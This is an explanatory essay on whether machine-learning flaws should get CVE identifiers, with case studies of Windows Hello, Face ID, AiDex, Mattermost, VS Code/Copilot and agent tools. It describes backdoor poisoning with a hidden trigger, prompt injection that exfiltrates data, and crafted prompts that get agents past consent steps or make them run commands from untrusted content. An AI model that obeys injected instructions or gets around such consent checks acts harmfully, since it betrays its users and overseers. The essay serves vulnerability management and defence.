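The burden might never arise. Spring and colleagues expect that simple scans wouldn't detect vulnerable learning algorithms. One outcome they foresee is an ID that nobody ever matches to a deployed system, in which case the agency would carry on as before.

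Dempsey and Grotto worry more about flaws that have no CVE ID. Automated tools are likely to rely on these IDs, and engineers tend to focus on vulnerabilities that have them, so a flaw filed only as a weakness may get no attention. They suggest that the federal government fund research or convene a working group on how to manage AI vulnerabilities routinely without a numbering system.

### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

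NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes that CVE IDs generally go to applications and *frameworks*, the software that loads a model's weights and runs it, rather than to models. Models have files and versions, so assigning a CVE ID to a model avoids some of the problems with assigning one to an algorithm. NVIDIA supplies both models and frameworks, so its proposal would generally exempt its models but not its frameworks. It would also send many reports to application developers, some of whom are NVIDIA's customers.

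NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should have an ID:

- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem particular to this model, so that an ID would help users find and repair it, or would the ID only restate an attack that works on all models?

NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost all cases. For each main kind of attack, it says where it would place the fault.

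| Attack | What the attacker does | Where NVIDIA places the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model | Sends many queries and reconstructs the model's weights or behaviour from the replies | The application or service, for allowing unlimited queries or returning too much detail |
| Extracting training data | Works out whether a record was in the training data, or gets the model to reproduce it | The system around the model |
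| Adversarial input | Alters an input so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden answer | The application, for failing to detect or limit such inputs |
| Code hidden in a model file | Gets the victim's computer to run the code when it loads the file | The framework or the file format |
| Poisoned training data | Plants a hidden behaviour in the model during training | Possibly the model itself |

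To explain this division, NVIDIA compares models to databases. In blind SQL injection, an attacker sends commands to a database through an application that fails to block them and doesn't display the results. The attacker asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether a password's first letter comes before M, and infers the answers from how the application behaves. Enough questions reveal the whole password. The database works correctly throughout, and the application is at fault for letting the attacker write the queries.

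The comparison works well for copying a model, where the attacker collects too many genuine answers and the service could have imposed a limit. It works less well for adversarial inputs, because a fooled classifier gives a false answer. A face-login product also can't refuse to examine strangers' photographs, since its purpose is to tell strangers from the owner.

The remedies differ too. Developers know how to keep outside text from becoming part of a database command, but they have no reliable way to tell a doctored photograph from an unaltered one. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Lai and Spring call adversarial inputs "practically different" from ordinary input validation problems, even if the idea is similar. If an application received a CVE ID for failing to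 filter such inputs, its developer might have no complete fix either.

Another problem with NVIDIA's first question is that "intended function" can mean two things. A classifier that labels a stranger "owner" has done the arithmetic its weights require, and in that sense it works as designed. But its makers intended it to tell the owner from strangers, and it failed to do so. A program with a buffer overflow also carries out its instructions exactly as written, but people still consider the overflow a flaw.

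NVIDIA also describes the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability more strictly than the program does. NVIDIA says a vulnerability must violate a *guarantee* of confidentiality, integrity or availability, while the program requires a negative impact on one of them. The difference matters because few vendors guarantee how a model will behave when someone is trying to fool it.

### The exception for poisoned models

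An attacker who can tamper with training data can plant a *backdoor*. For example, the attacker might add pictures of many different objects, each with a small yellow square in the corner and the label "stop sign". The trained classifier does well on ordinary tests, but it labels anything with a yellow square as a stop sign.

NVIDIA accepts that a deliberately backdoored model may deserve a CVE ID, because people can track the poisoned weights as a distinct item and reproduce the behaviour. Even then, it often prefers supply-chain measures, such as checking where the data came from and whether a file is authentic.

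This exception is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's defence of other models. The backdoored classifier also applies its weights exactly as training left them. If that defence holds for an ordinary classifier that misreads a doctored photograph, it should also hold for the backdoored one. The attacker's malice can't distinguish the two, because neither CERT/CC's nor the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability depends on whether someone caused the flaw on purpose.

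A better reason for the exception is that users can act on the record. They can search for the poisoned file, delete it and install a clean version. But someone who replaces an ordinary classifier because it is easy to fool will probably get another that is easy to fool. This is NVIDIA's best point, and it comes from the second question, but it holds only to a degree. Some adversarially trained models resist attacks that defeat a standard model every time, so switching to one would reduce a user's risk without eliminating it.

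### Does it matter that every system shares the flaw?

All standard networks may be susceptible to adversarial inputs, but a particular attack often works on only some of them. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, give the example of a phone whose face recognition adapts to its owner. An image that deceives one person's phone may have no effect on another's, even though both phones started with the same model.

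This helps the case for CVE IDs less than it might seem, because CVE IDs identify flaws in products, and a flaw that exists only in one person's adapted model affects a single deployed instance. But if many phones of the same type accepted doctored images, the manufacturer would have a reportable flaw, even if each phone needed its own image.

A vendor who says that every classifier has a flaw is also admitting that it should have expected that flaw. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, summarise a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme held in July 2022. They consider whether the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, might pursue a company for deploying a vulnerable AI system. They knew of no case that had directly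 made this claim, but they could easily imagine one, especially if the flaw came from features common to all machine-learning models, because the company could reasonably have anticipated it.

Dempsey and Grotto ask whether people should assume that all such systems are vulnerable, even without a specific report. They are reluctant to rule out machine learning in every safety-critical setting, but think risk assessments should lean towards assuming the model is vulnerable. If everyone followed that advice, a CVE ID for gradient descent would add little. A report about a particular product would still be useful, because it would show that its other safeguards had failed to contain the problem.

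### Who would make the repair?

The usual reply to the point about ownership is that the CVE Program has assigned IDs to flaws in protocols and cryptographic algorithms. CVE-2014-3566 is a flaw in SSL 3.0, an old protocol for protecting web connections, and a flaw in the hash algorithm MD5 has an ID as well. Spring and colleagues also mention DES, an encryption standard. Researchers found flaws in it in the early 1990s, and every protocol that used DES inherited them.

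These precedents show that an ID can identify something abstract, but they don't answer the analysts' objection, because no standards body is responsible for gradient descent.

Spring and colleagues tried to clarify ownership by considering patents. They reason that someone can patent a specific model for a specific purpose, but not a general algorithm such as logistic regression. By that reasoning, gradient descent has no patent owner either, and the group could not settle the question of ownership to its satisfaction. Patents may be a poor guide anyway, because a patent doesn't oblige its holder to maintain the invention.

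Lohn and Hoffman give a reason to worry less that these flaws have no owner. They expect responsibility for machine-learning flaws to shift from vendors to users, who can decide whether to turn off face unlocking or which data is too sensitive to keep on a phone. They therefore want people who disclose flaws to inform users and security managers as well as vendors. A warning about gradient descent could then reach the people who need it even if no vendor could act on it.

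But this could let vendors off too easily. The vendor of the face-login product, not the owner of the bank account, chose to base a security decision on a classifier that attackers could fool with a photograph. The vendor can change that design even though it doesn't own gradient descent. Dempsey and Grotto say that proper responses to an AI vulnerability include withdrawing the system or not deploying it. They add that negligence and product liability law may push vendors to change or remove a product once someone has told them it is vulnerable, at least where harm is foreseeable.

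### Living with a flaw that has no fix

Security teams often have to manage vulnerabilities that nobody can fully repair. Lohn and Hoffman compare machine-learning flaws with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor vulnerabilities whose fixes came slowly and reduced computers' performance. They also cite the WannaCry attack of 2017, which hit Britain's National Health Service hard because it still used Windows XP systems that had no patch for a known vulnerability. The lack of a patch made the flaw more dangerous, but it was still a vulnerability.

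They give four reasons why a vendor might leave a machine-learning flaw alone. There may be no perfect fix, retraining may cost too much, the more secure model may perform worse, or protecting against one attack may make another easier. For instance, a defence that makes it harder to hide a tank in a picture may make it easier to fake one. In one competition, the winning defence required extra training on more than a billion images and reduced a classifier's accuracy from 79% to 62%, yet attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

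Only the lack of a perfect fix supports the analysts' premise as they stated it. In the other cases, the vendor could improve the model but decides the improvement isn't worth the price. OpenAI, for example, found a bug affecting GPT-3, an early large language model, but judged it too minor to justify retraining at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. Such decisions can be reasonable, but customers can't weigh the remaining risk if nobody tells them about it.

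Musser and colleagues also treat unfixable flaws as vulnerabilities. They adopt CERT/CC's definition, which applies whether or not a fix exists. They expect developers to focus on limiting the damage, and warn that those who can't fully patch a system may be more likely to leave it online with known vulnerabilities.

### Products that attackers can't reach

The analysts were right that an attacker can reach some models more easily than others, but the same is true of ordinary software. Spring and colleagues mention SMB, a file-sharing protocol. Administrators should let only a trusted local network reach an SMB service. This doesn't remove SMB's vulnerabilities, but it keeps most attackers away from them. The IDs remain useful because each administrator can look up the flaw and check whether the service is exposed.

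This check is much harder for gradient descent because nobody keeps a list of the products that depend on it. The objection is therefore somewhat persuasive against numbering the algorithm. It is not very persuasive against numbering a flaw in a named product, because a tester who has broken into an account with a doctored photograph has already shown that attackers can reach the classifier.

It is sometimes hard to decide what counts as an attack. Musser and colleagues point out that a person may wear sunglasses to make facial recognition harder, and that developers may regard this as normal behaviour. They describe "deep uncertainty" about which AI problems are vulnerabilities. Knowing what a product is for removes some of that uncertainty. A login system is meant to keep strangers out, so it has failed at security if sunglasses let a stranger in, but is only inconvenient if they stop the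 owner from logging in.

### Can "weakness" become an excuse?

Lohn and Hoffman describe a British government policy of not disclosing vulnerabilities in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design". The government reasons that fixing one flaw brings no benefit if the software is inherently vulnerable. Lohn and Hoffman warn that the same logic, applied to machine learning, could leave users of many systems unaware of the risks. A user who can't get a fix may still want to stop using the system.

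Vendors could reason in a similar way. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. The title of a later version of the study, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, is a quotation, and it shows how easily a vendor could set a report aside by calling the flaw "inherent". But the percentages don't show that vendors lack reporting channels because they regard AI flaws as inherent, since some may never have thought about the matter.

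Calling an AI flaw a "weakness" shouldn't exempt it from US federal agencies' policies for handling vulnerability reports. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which requires these policies, defines a vulnerability as a "weakness" that someone could exploit or trigger. Dempsey and Grotto conclude that flaws in AI systems fall within this definition, but fear that agencies will overlook them because the directive doesn't mention AI. Dempsey (2021) calls this a dilemma in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, because existing policies should already cover AI, but many people may not realise this unless the policies mention it.

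*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) instead proposes a separate process for "flaws", which it defines as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. An adjudication process would decide which reports were valid. This would avoid some arguments about the word "vulnerability", but the word "unexpected" could cause new ones, because people now expect an ordinary classifier to misread adversarial inputs.

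Participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe saw no need for separate processes. They thought CVE IDs, CVSS scores and coordinated disclosure were probably broad enough to cover many AI vulnerabilities. Dempsey and Grotto had gone further in 2021, concluding that AI vulnerabilities already fit within existing practices for researching, disclosing and managing vulnerabilities, although they were uncertain whether the CVE and CVSS systems could accommodate them.

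This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the same people appear repeatedly. Spring, Dempsey and Lohn all co-wrote the 2023 report, and Spring commented on the Stanford working paper. Daniel Rohrer, an NVIDIA vice president, also co-wrote the 2023 report, though he and his co-authors don't necessarily endorse every recommendation.

### Two different conclusions

The analysts' premises support the conclusion that the general susceptibility to adversarial inputs is a weakness, but not the conclusion that no product can have a vulnerability of this kind.

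A flaw that is nearly universal and has no owner or specific remedy fits better in a catalogue of general mistakes than in a list of things to patch. CWE already has an entry for it, CWE-1039. Spring and colleagues observe that this entry is broader than either of the things they considered numbering, and that a particular algorithm or model could be an example of it.

The support is practical, though, and doesn't come from the definitions. The flaw in gradient descent still satisfies CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, and MD5 is an example of a weakness that also has its own CVE ID. If researchers found a different training method whose models reliably resisted adversarial inputs, developers could switch to it, much as they moved from MD5 to stronger algorithms. The case for giving gradient descent a CVE ID would then be much better.

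The conclusion about products also depends on the premise that a product's vulnerability is only the flaw in its learning algorithm. That is false for the face-login product, because its vendor also decided to open an account based on the classifier's output alone. A competitor might use an equally fragile classifier but also ask for a PIN. The premise about exposure even counts against the conclusion, because it implies that some products are more exposed than others.

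None of these analysts defends the sweeping claim about products. Spring and colleagues went on to consider IDs for trained models, and NVIDIA accepts that an application may warrant one. Lai and Spring later wrote that AI engineers "must institute" identifiers such as CVE IDs. They didn't specify whether to assign the IDs to algorithms, models or finished products, so their statement is compatible with calling the general flaw a weakness.

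NVIDIA's narrower claim, that models themselves should almost never have IDs, is reasonable for a general-purpose detector whose distributor makes no promises about security and doesn't know how people will use it. It is less convincing for a model that a vendor trains for one security task and ships inside its own product. Apple, for example, repaired a flaw in Face ID by improving its machine-learning models, even though the flaw's ID belonged to a named product.

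## Which reported cases have been treated as product vulnerabilities?

Vendors have given CVE IDs to machine-learning flaws that other products share. Microsoft assigned one after researchers signed in to Windows with a video of the account's owner, and Apple's Face ID has one because a three-dimensional likeness of the user could unlock the phone. Other vendors have IDs for products that used a language model's output without checking it enough. There are few such records, and some have a CWE label that doesn't match the flaw.

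### How many records carry the two labels?

In July 2026, GCVE listed six distinct vulnerabilities under two MITRE entries, three under CWE-1039 (adversarial input) and three under CWE-1426 (unvalidated generative output). GCVE's count for CWE-1039 was six because it also collects advisories from GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, and it counted each flaw twice, as a CVE record and as a GitHub advisory. Another database, which counts only CVE records, has three under CWE-1039.

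| CWE label | Record | Published | Product | Severity (0 to 10) | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | CVE-2023-20071 | November 2023 | Several Cisco security products | 5.8 | Not given in the record |
| CWE-1039 | CVE-2025-26644 | April 2025 | Windows Hello | 5.1 | Windows updates of 8 April 2025 |
| CWE-1039 | CVE-2025-3578 | April 2025 | AiDex | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| CWE-1426 | CVE-2025-31363 | April 2025 | Mattermost | 3.0 | 10.6.0 and updates to three older series |
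| CWE-1426 | CVE-2025-62453 | November 2025 | Visual Studio Code | 5.0 | 1.105.0 |
| CWE-1426 | CVE-2025-55074 | November 2025 | Mattermost | 3.0 | 11.0.0 and updates to two older series |

The AiDex score uses CVSS 4.0 and the others use CVSS 3.1, so the scores are only roughly comparable. CISA assessed five of the six flaws and knew of no attacks that had used them, and Cisco knew of none that had used the sixth. CISA's assessments were made on the day each record was published, so they don't reflect later events.

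Databases disagree partly because of duplicates, but also because they label the same flaw differently. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-26644* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the Windows Hello flaw's type as "Unavailable / Other", although Microsoft assigned it CWE-1039 in its own record.

A search by CWE label will miss some relevant cases because they never receive the label. GCVE's list for CWE-1039 doesn't include Apple's Face ID record. The three records GCVE lists for CWE-1426 include neither PandasAI nor CVE-2024-3402, MITRE's own example of that weakness. CVE-2024-3402 is probably missing because its CVE record carries a different label. MITRE warns that its examples are only a selection of the relevant CVE records.

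### Windows Hello and the infrared video

Windows Hello lets people sign in to a computer with their face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Its face login used an infrared camera by default, which works in poor light. People generally considered infrared face logins secure because no commercial screen could readily show a face in infrared.

Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) showed in *Red Bleed* that this assumption was wrong. They built a suitable screen for less than $400, played an infrared video of an enrolled user's face to the camera, and got into the account. Videos that a generative model had produced with the help of ordinary colour images also worked. They tested face-recognition modules from HP, Dell and Lenovo, and all three were vulnerable.

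Face login is supposed to open an account only when its owner is present, but in this case it opened the account for someone holding a screen. This clearly violated that policy, so nobody had to decide what error rate was acceptable or whether the mistake affected security.

The researchers confirmed the attack on 25 September 2024 and immediately told Microsoft and the three computer makers. HP, Dell and Lenovo verified the findings and left Microsoft to fix the problem. In January 2025, Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and said it would release a fix in June. It released the fix early, on 8 April, and published the CVE record the same day. Hu and colleagues had agreed to keep their work private until then, and afterwards released their code and hardware design.

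According to Microsoft's *April 8, 2025—KB5055523 (OS Build 26100.3775)* (2025), face login now "requires color cameras to see a visible face when signing in". This adds a check around the recogniser. The notice doesn't mention any change to the recognition model, though Microsoft may have made one.

Windows Hello already had an optional setting, enhanced anti-spoofing, that used both cameras and stopped the attack. Microsoft's fix seems to make a similar check compulsory. This makes logging in less convenient, because the camera now needs enough light to capture a face in colour. TechRadar's *Microsoft has made it harder to log in to Windows 11* reports that facial recognition no longer works in the dark, and that some users may have mistaken the change for a bug.

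Microsoft disclosed little about the flaw itself. The description in its CVE record is mostly the old name of CWE-1039 with "Windows Hello" added, and it doesn't mention infrared or video. CIRCL's *MSRC_CVE-2025-26644* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, adds that nobody had publicly disclosed or exploited the flaw before the fix and that Microsoft thought exploitation less likely. Microsoft also credited the three researchers. It told customers which Windows builds were safe, but they had to read the researchers' paper to find out what had gone wrong.

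### Is this really an adversarial input?

In its entry on adversarial input, MITRE describes the Windows Hello flaw as spoofing biometric data with "adversarial input perturbations". Hu and colleagues describe it differently, contrasting their attack with patterned eyeglasses, stickers and make-up, which exploit the quirks of a particular recognition algorithm. In the basic version of their attack, the video shows the right person's unaltered face. The recogniser correctly identified the face but did not detect that it was on a screen.

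The label can still apply if the concept to recognise is taken to be "the owner is present". The system then detected an incorrect concept, and a video produced by a generative model is a constructed input. But MITRE asks analysts to find the original mistake first, and that was arguably the insecure default of accepting infrared evidence alone when a stronger check was available.

The case nevertheless suggests that a widely shared flaw can be a vulnerability in one vendor's product. Hu and colleagues say the problem is not limited to one device or supplier, and they expect infrared iris and palmprint readers without better safeguards to be open to the same kind of attack. Microsoft still assigned an ID for Windows Hello because it had a product to repair. The maker of an iris reader would have to repair its own product, so that flaw would probably need a separate ID.

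However, these products share a design assumption about screens, not a learning algorithm, so someone can accept everything Microsoft did and still think that gradient descent should have no CVE ID.

### Face ID and a repair to the models

In Apple's Face ID case, CVE-2019-8760, a three-dimensional likeness of the enrolled user could unlock a phone, which violated the same policy as in the Windows Hello case. This case is closer to the disputed question because Apple repaired the models themselves, in iOS 13 in 2019.

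Apple revealed little in its notice about what it had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the new models reject every likeness of this kind or only ones similar to the one in the report. A complete defence would be surprising, because researchers have found it hard to make recognisers robust. A vendor can apparently close a case like this once the reported attack fails, even if another attack might succeed. Much the same is true of ordinary software, where a patch for one memory flaw doesn't prove that the program has no others.

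An attack that works on one face login may not work on another. Face ID projects a pattern of light to measure the shape of a face, which Hu and colleagues say would stop their flat-screen attack. The reported attack on Face ID used a three-dimensional likeness. Each product had safeguards that were missing or switched off in the other, so a report about one would describe more than a general weakness of face recognition.

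### Do the Cisco and AiDex records belong under CWE-1039?

CVE-2023-20071 is a flaw in Snort, an engine that several Cisco products use to inspect network traffic for attacks. The flaw was in the part that handles FTP, a method of transferring files, and it let specially crafted traffic bypass inspection and deliver a malicious payload. Cisco found the problem itself and linked it to five internal defect reports.

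Nothing in the record suggests that a trained model was involved. The CWE-1039 label arguably still applies, because the entry covers automated mechanisms "such as machine learning", which doesn't exclude other kinds, and MITRE lists automated cyber defence among the technologies that attackers target. When Cisco chose the label, the entry's name also still began with "Automated Recognition Mechanism", which could describe any detection engine.

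The entry still fits this case poorly. MITRE's examples involve recognizing images and sound, and it now groups the entry with weaknesses specific to AI. An FTP inspector follows the rules of a protocol, so the mistake was probably in how it read the traffic. A more specific label would point Cisco's developers to that mistake. The case looks mislabelled, although the public description is too brief to show which label would be right.

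The doubt about this record concerns only its CWE label. The record names a product, identifies a flaw in one module and lists many affected versions. If Cisco applied the CVE Program's current rule about imperfect detection techniques, the flaw would probably qualify for an ID under the exception for specific flaws in one implementation.

The AiDex case is harder to judge. According to INCIBE, which assigned CVE-2025-3578, a malicious signed-in user could misuse the product's chatbot to list other people's credentials and create or change accounts. AiDex version 1.7 fixed this.

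INCIBE published the record on 15 April 2025, twelve days after MITRE rewrote CWE-1039 to mention chatbots and prompt injection, and it used the entry's new name. INCIBE's choice of CWE-1039 is defensible given the entry's wording, but it is much less useful as a statement of the cause. A chatbot that is easy to mislead still can't reveal other users' credentials unless the product gives it access to them. The underlying mistake was more likely a missing check on what the person using the chatbot was allowed to see and do.

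The published information doesn't show whether CWE-1039 is the right label, because AiDex has not said what it changed in version 1.7. If the update added an authorisation check, the label is wrong. If it only trained or instructed the chatbot to refuse such requests, CWE-1039 describes the repair better, but a cleverly worded request might still give access to the same accounts.

In the record, INCIBE describes the attacker as authenticated but calculates the severity score as if the attacker needed no privileges. This probably makes the score too high.

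So none of the three records under CWE-1039 is clearly a case of someone altering an input so that a trained model misidentifies it, though the Windows Hello record comes closest. A researcher who used the label to count successful attacks of this kind would get a total of three, even though there may be none among these records.

### What vendors repaired when they trusted a model's output

CVE-2025-62453 covers a failure to validate generative output in GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes code, and Visual Studio Code, the Microsoft editor in which many people use it. The failure let an attacker get past a security feature. The attacker needed an account on the computer and some action by a user. Microsoft has not said in the record which feature failed, so the violated policy is only partly public.

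Microsoft fixed the flaw in the editor, Visual Studio Code, with version 1.105.0. The record's title names Copilot, but the only affected product listed is Visual Studio Code, with no language model included. The affected versions start at 1.0.0, which is several years older than Copilot, so customers can use the range to decide whether to upgrade, but not to determine when the flaw was introduced.

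Microsoft used two labels, CWE-1426 and CWE-693. CWE-693 is the broad entry for failures of a protection mechanism, and it is useful because readers can learn from it that a safeguard existed and didn't work.

Mattermost is a messaging product for teams, and its AI plugin can consult Jira, a program for tracking tasks. In CVE-2025-31363, the plugin did not restrict which internet domains the language model could send requests to. Someone with an account could use prompt injection to extract data from servers that the victim could reach. The flaw was in the plugin's Jira tool and violated the policy of confidentiality. Mattermost found the flaw itself and released four corrected versions.

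The repair in this case can be simple. The language model may still follow a hostile instruction and generate a request to the wrong server, but the request fails if the plugin permits only approved domains. Mattermost's account of the flaw suggests a restriction of this kind, though it doesn't describe the fix in detail.

The other Mattermost record, CVE-2025-55074, fits CWE-1426 poorly. Mattermost's Agents plugin failed to enforce access permissions, which let other users see when someone had read a channel. Mattermost doesn't mention a model producing unsafe output. Unless the information leaked through an agent's replies, this was an ordinary permission flaw in an AI plugin. The record is probably an example of the misinterpretation MITRE warns about.

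CVE-2024-3402 was a flaw in how an interface for ChatGPT handled replies that could contain scripts. The interface's developers could fix it without help from OpenAI, which makes the model.

The flaws in these cases were in an editor, a plugin and a web interface, and none required a new model. The cases are limited evidence of how such flaws are usually repaired, because CWE-1426 covers only products that fail to check output, so records with that label will naturally lead to repairs outside the model. Vendors do sometimes repair the model, as in Apple's case.

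### How common are AI flaws among CVE records?

Because labels give a poor count, Maugeri (2025) tried reading the CVE records instead. The study, *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, was presented at the AISec 2025 workshop on AI and security and covers about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. Maugeri built a system of several AI agents, in which one part proposes a category for each record and another critiques the proposal. The system then matches attacks on AI to NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2.

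| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Non-AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain (traditional flaws in software that AI products depend on) | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI (flaws that expose AI to attacks such as those in NIST's taxonomy) | 0.52% | 670 |

The numbers in the last column and the share for records unrelated to AI are calculated from Maugeri's percentages. About two-thirds of the AI-related records concern traditional flaws, such as a buffer overflow in a machine-learning library. This agrees with MITRE's observation that common weaknesses cause many AI vulnerabilities. Maugeri also found that vendors and researchers disclosed more adversarial flaws from 2024 onwards, and that some of NIST's categories had little coverage.

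The abstract gives no error rate for the classifying system, and even a small one could greatly change the count of adversarial flaws. If the system wrongly put 0.5% of the unrelated records in that category, it would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the 670 the study found. It could also miss real cases. The count is best treated as a rough estimate until someone compares a sample with careful human judgements.

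Human judges would find some of the records hard to classify too. A reader of Microsoft's Windows Hello record would probably call it an adversarial attack on AI, because the description repeats the name of CWE-1039, but the researchers' paper makes that classification much less certain. Maugeri recommends writing more detailed CVE descriptions and using other sources, such as full advisories, which would help in cases like this one.

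Even half of Maugeri's estimate of adversarial records would be far more than the six records that carry CWE-1039 or CWE-1426. Some of the difference is legitimate because attacks on AI include prompt injection and poisoned data, which can be labeled in other ways. By mid-October 2026, GCVE's *CWE-1427* listed 19 vulnerabilities under the prompt construction entry alone, though some may be duplicates from GitHub.

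### Four reports and the same questions

The cases suggest four questions for anyone who receives a report about a machine-learning flaw. Does the report name a product? Which policy did the behaviour violate? Could someone fix it? Would other products behave the same way? The last two overlap with NVIDIA's test for models, but here they apply to the whole product. The table gives the answers for four typical reports.

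| Report | Named product | Violated policy | Possible fix | Other products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open-source classifier labels a slightly altered picture of a dog "toaster" | Yes, a model file with a version | None that its maintainers have stated | Partial, through more robust training | Most ordinary classifiers would make similar mistakes |
| A face login opens an account for a video of the owner | Yes | Only the owner may sign in | Yes, by adding a second kind of evidence | Some would reject the video |
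| A bookshop's chatbot writes insults after an unusual request | Yes, but the service may have no version number | The shop's rules on content | Partial, since another wording may work | Many would do the same |
| An agent reads a web page and runs a command hidden in it | Yes | Only the user may give the agent orders | Yes, by limiting what the agent can run | Depends on their safeguards |

The face login and the agent are reportable. On these facts, the classifier has only a weakness, and the chatbot probably does too. Small changes to the facts can change each answer.

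A claim by a classifier's maintainers could turn its weakness to adversarial inputs into a vulnerability. For example, they might publish a certificate that no change to an input below a certain size can alter the label. If a tester finds a smaller change that does, the certificate is wrong, and the maintainers can look for the error in their proof or code. That error could qualify as a vulnerability if people rely on the certificate for security decisions.

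The answer is less clear if the maintainers only advertise "improved robustness". Even the most robust classifiers fail on many altered images, so a single failure doesn't contradict the claim. A tester might show that the model does no better than an ordinary one, but that would be evidence of inaccurate advertising as much as of a security flaw.

The report could also go to an organization that uses the classifier. If a children's website uses it to block violent pictures, someone who gets such a picture past it has violated the website's policy. The website's operators can add human reviewers or a second filter even if the maintainers don't change the model. The operators may still argue that their filter is an imperfect detection technique, and that the CVE Program's rules usually don't treat getting past one as a vulnerability.

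It isn't always obvious whose product has the flaw. In the Windows Hello face login case, computer makers supplied the cameras and Microsoft supplied the login software. All four companies received the report and agreed that Microsoft should handle it. If one camera had been sending poor images because of its own faulty software, its maker would have had a separate flaw to fix.

A report would also be difficult to judge if an identical twin opened the owner's account without altering anything. The policy that only the owner may sign in would have failed, but if the maker had warned customers that the product can't always tell twins apart, this would be a known limit on accuracy. If the maker had advertised that the product could tell twins apart, the same event would be much stronger grounds for a report.

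A chatbot that fails to check its replies for insults can have a CWE weakness even if the insult is not a CVE vulnerability. MITRE's CWE-1426 covers content policies, while the CVE Program looks for harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

The answer changes if the chatbot reveals another customer's orders, because that breaches confidentiality. AiDex received an ID for a chatbot that disclosed credentials, and it would make little sense to read that record as a complaint that the chatbot said something forbidden. The shop could also fix this problem more reliably by preventing the chatbot from reading orders that don't belong to the person asking.

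Whether a chatbot violates a security policy by reciting its hidden instructions can depend on what its developer wrote in them. If they contain a password, reciting them is clearly a leak. If they only tell the chatbot to be polite and recommend books, the developer may have preferred to keep them private without depending on their secrecy, and analysts could reasonably disagree about whether reciting them is a violation.

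Dangerous advice is also hard to classify, because the harm may fall on people outside the system while its data and services remain intact. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon could do far more harm than one that leaks an order history, but analysts who follow the CVE Program's definition closely might refuse an ID for the weapon instructions. The developer would still have good reason to act on the report.

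Recent records support treating flaws in AI agents as product vulnerabilities. According to GCVE, a crafted prompt could bypass the step in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that asks a person for consent before running Python code. Amazon assigned CVE-2026-78379 and fixed the tools in version 0.8.5. CVE-2026-77931 covers MoviePilot, an open-source media manager whose agent could run commands from untrusted content. In October 2026, its record listed all versions up to 3.1.5 as affected and gave no fixed version.

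Both records carry CWE-1427, the label for prompts that mix users' text with developers' instructions. But Amazon's consent step was supposed to work even if the agent asked for something harmful, and MoviePilot's check for dangerous commands failed. An analyst could argue for a label that describes those failed safeguards, or for CWE-94 if the product ran the model's output as code. The case for a CVE ID is strong under any of these labels, but a trend report would count the vulnerability in a different category depending on which one was chosen.

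Cases where the user has turned off the consent prompt are harder to judge. The vendor can fairly say that the user allowed the agent to run commands without asking. The user might reply that this permission covered their own requests, not orders from a web page. If the vendor warned in its instructions that anything the agent reads could lead it to run commands, the user accepted a documented risk, and the vendor may reject the report. If the vendor described the setting only as a way to save time, the tester has a better argument that the default safeguards and the warning were inadequate.

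## What can an advisory say about a flaw that no vendor owns?

VU#425163, the CERT/CC note on gradient descent, lacks the product name, affected versions and update that an ordinary vulnerability note gives. CERT/CC explains in the vendor section that the information is "generic and does not describe any specific instance", so it notified no vendors and listed none. The note also has no CVE ID, and it displays a severity score of 0 because nobody filled in the metrics.

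An advisory can still describe the flaw's impact and give some general advice. Besides the attacks on facial recognition and on a Tesla, CERT/CC describes an attack that makes speech recognition transcribe words the attacker chooses. It adds that the real impact depends on what the model is used for.

CERT/CC first advises training and testing models with adversarial inputs. It calls adversarial training the only well-tested defence and says this makes attacks significantly harder but doesn't guarantee safety. For testing, it names three software libraries of known attacks: Cleverhans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit. It also advises defence in depth, which matters most for security tools such as malware detectors, because attackers choose what those tools examine.

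CERT/CC also warns against relying on pre-processing, because cleaning the data before it reaches the model doesn't work once the attacker knows about it. MITRE is more favourable and lists transforming inputs among its mitigations for CWE-1039. Spring and colleagues also suggest filtering out hostile patterns, although three of the CERT/CC note's four writers co-wrote their paper. A filter may well stop a careless attacker, but someone who read only one of these sources would misjudge how much to depend on it.

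### What could the owner of a system do?

Suppose a company has bought a camera system that unlocks the staff entrance when it recognises an employee. The facilities manager reads VU#425163 and wants to know whether it applies. If the product contains a neural network, its maker almost certainly trained it by gradient descent, but the brochure may not mention this. CERT/CC acknowledges that vendors tend not to disclose their algorithms, so the manager can reasonably assume that the advisory applies.

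She can't use adversarial training because she can't change the model's weights. The testing libraries won't help much either if the camera gives her no direct access to the model. She can ask the vendor whether it trained the model on adversarial inputs and which attacks it tried, and even a vague reply would be useful.

She can arrange defence in depth herself. She could require a staff card as well as a face, post a guard at the entrance, or use face recognition only on doors that protect nothing valuable. CERT/CC suggests none of these measures, so she has to think of them. She would also have to work out that the company's other camera, which counts cars in the car park, probably needs no extra protection.

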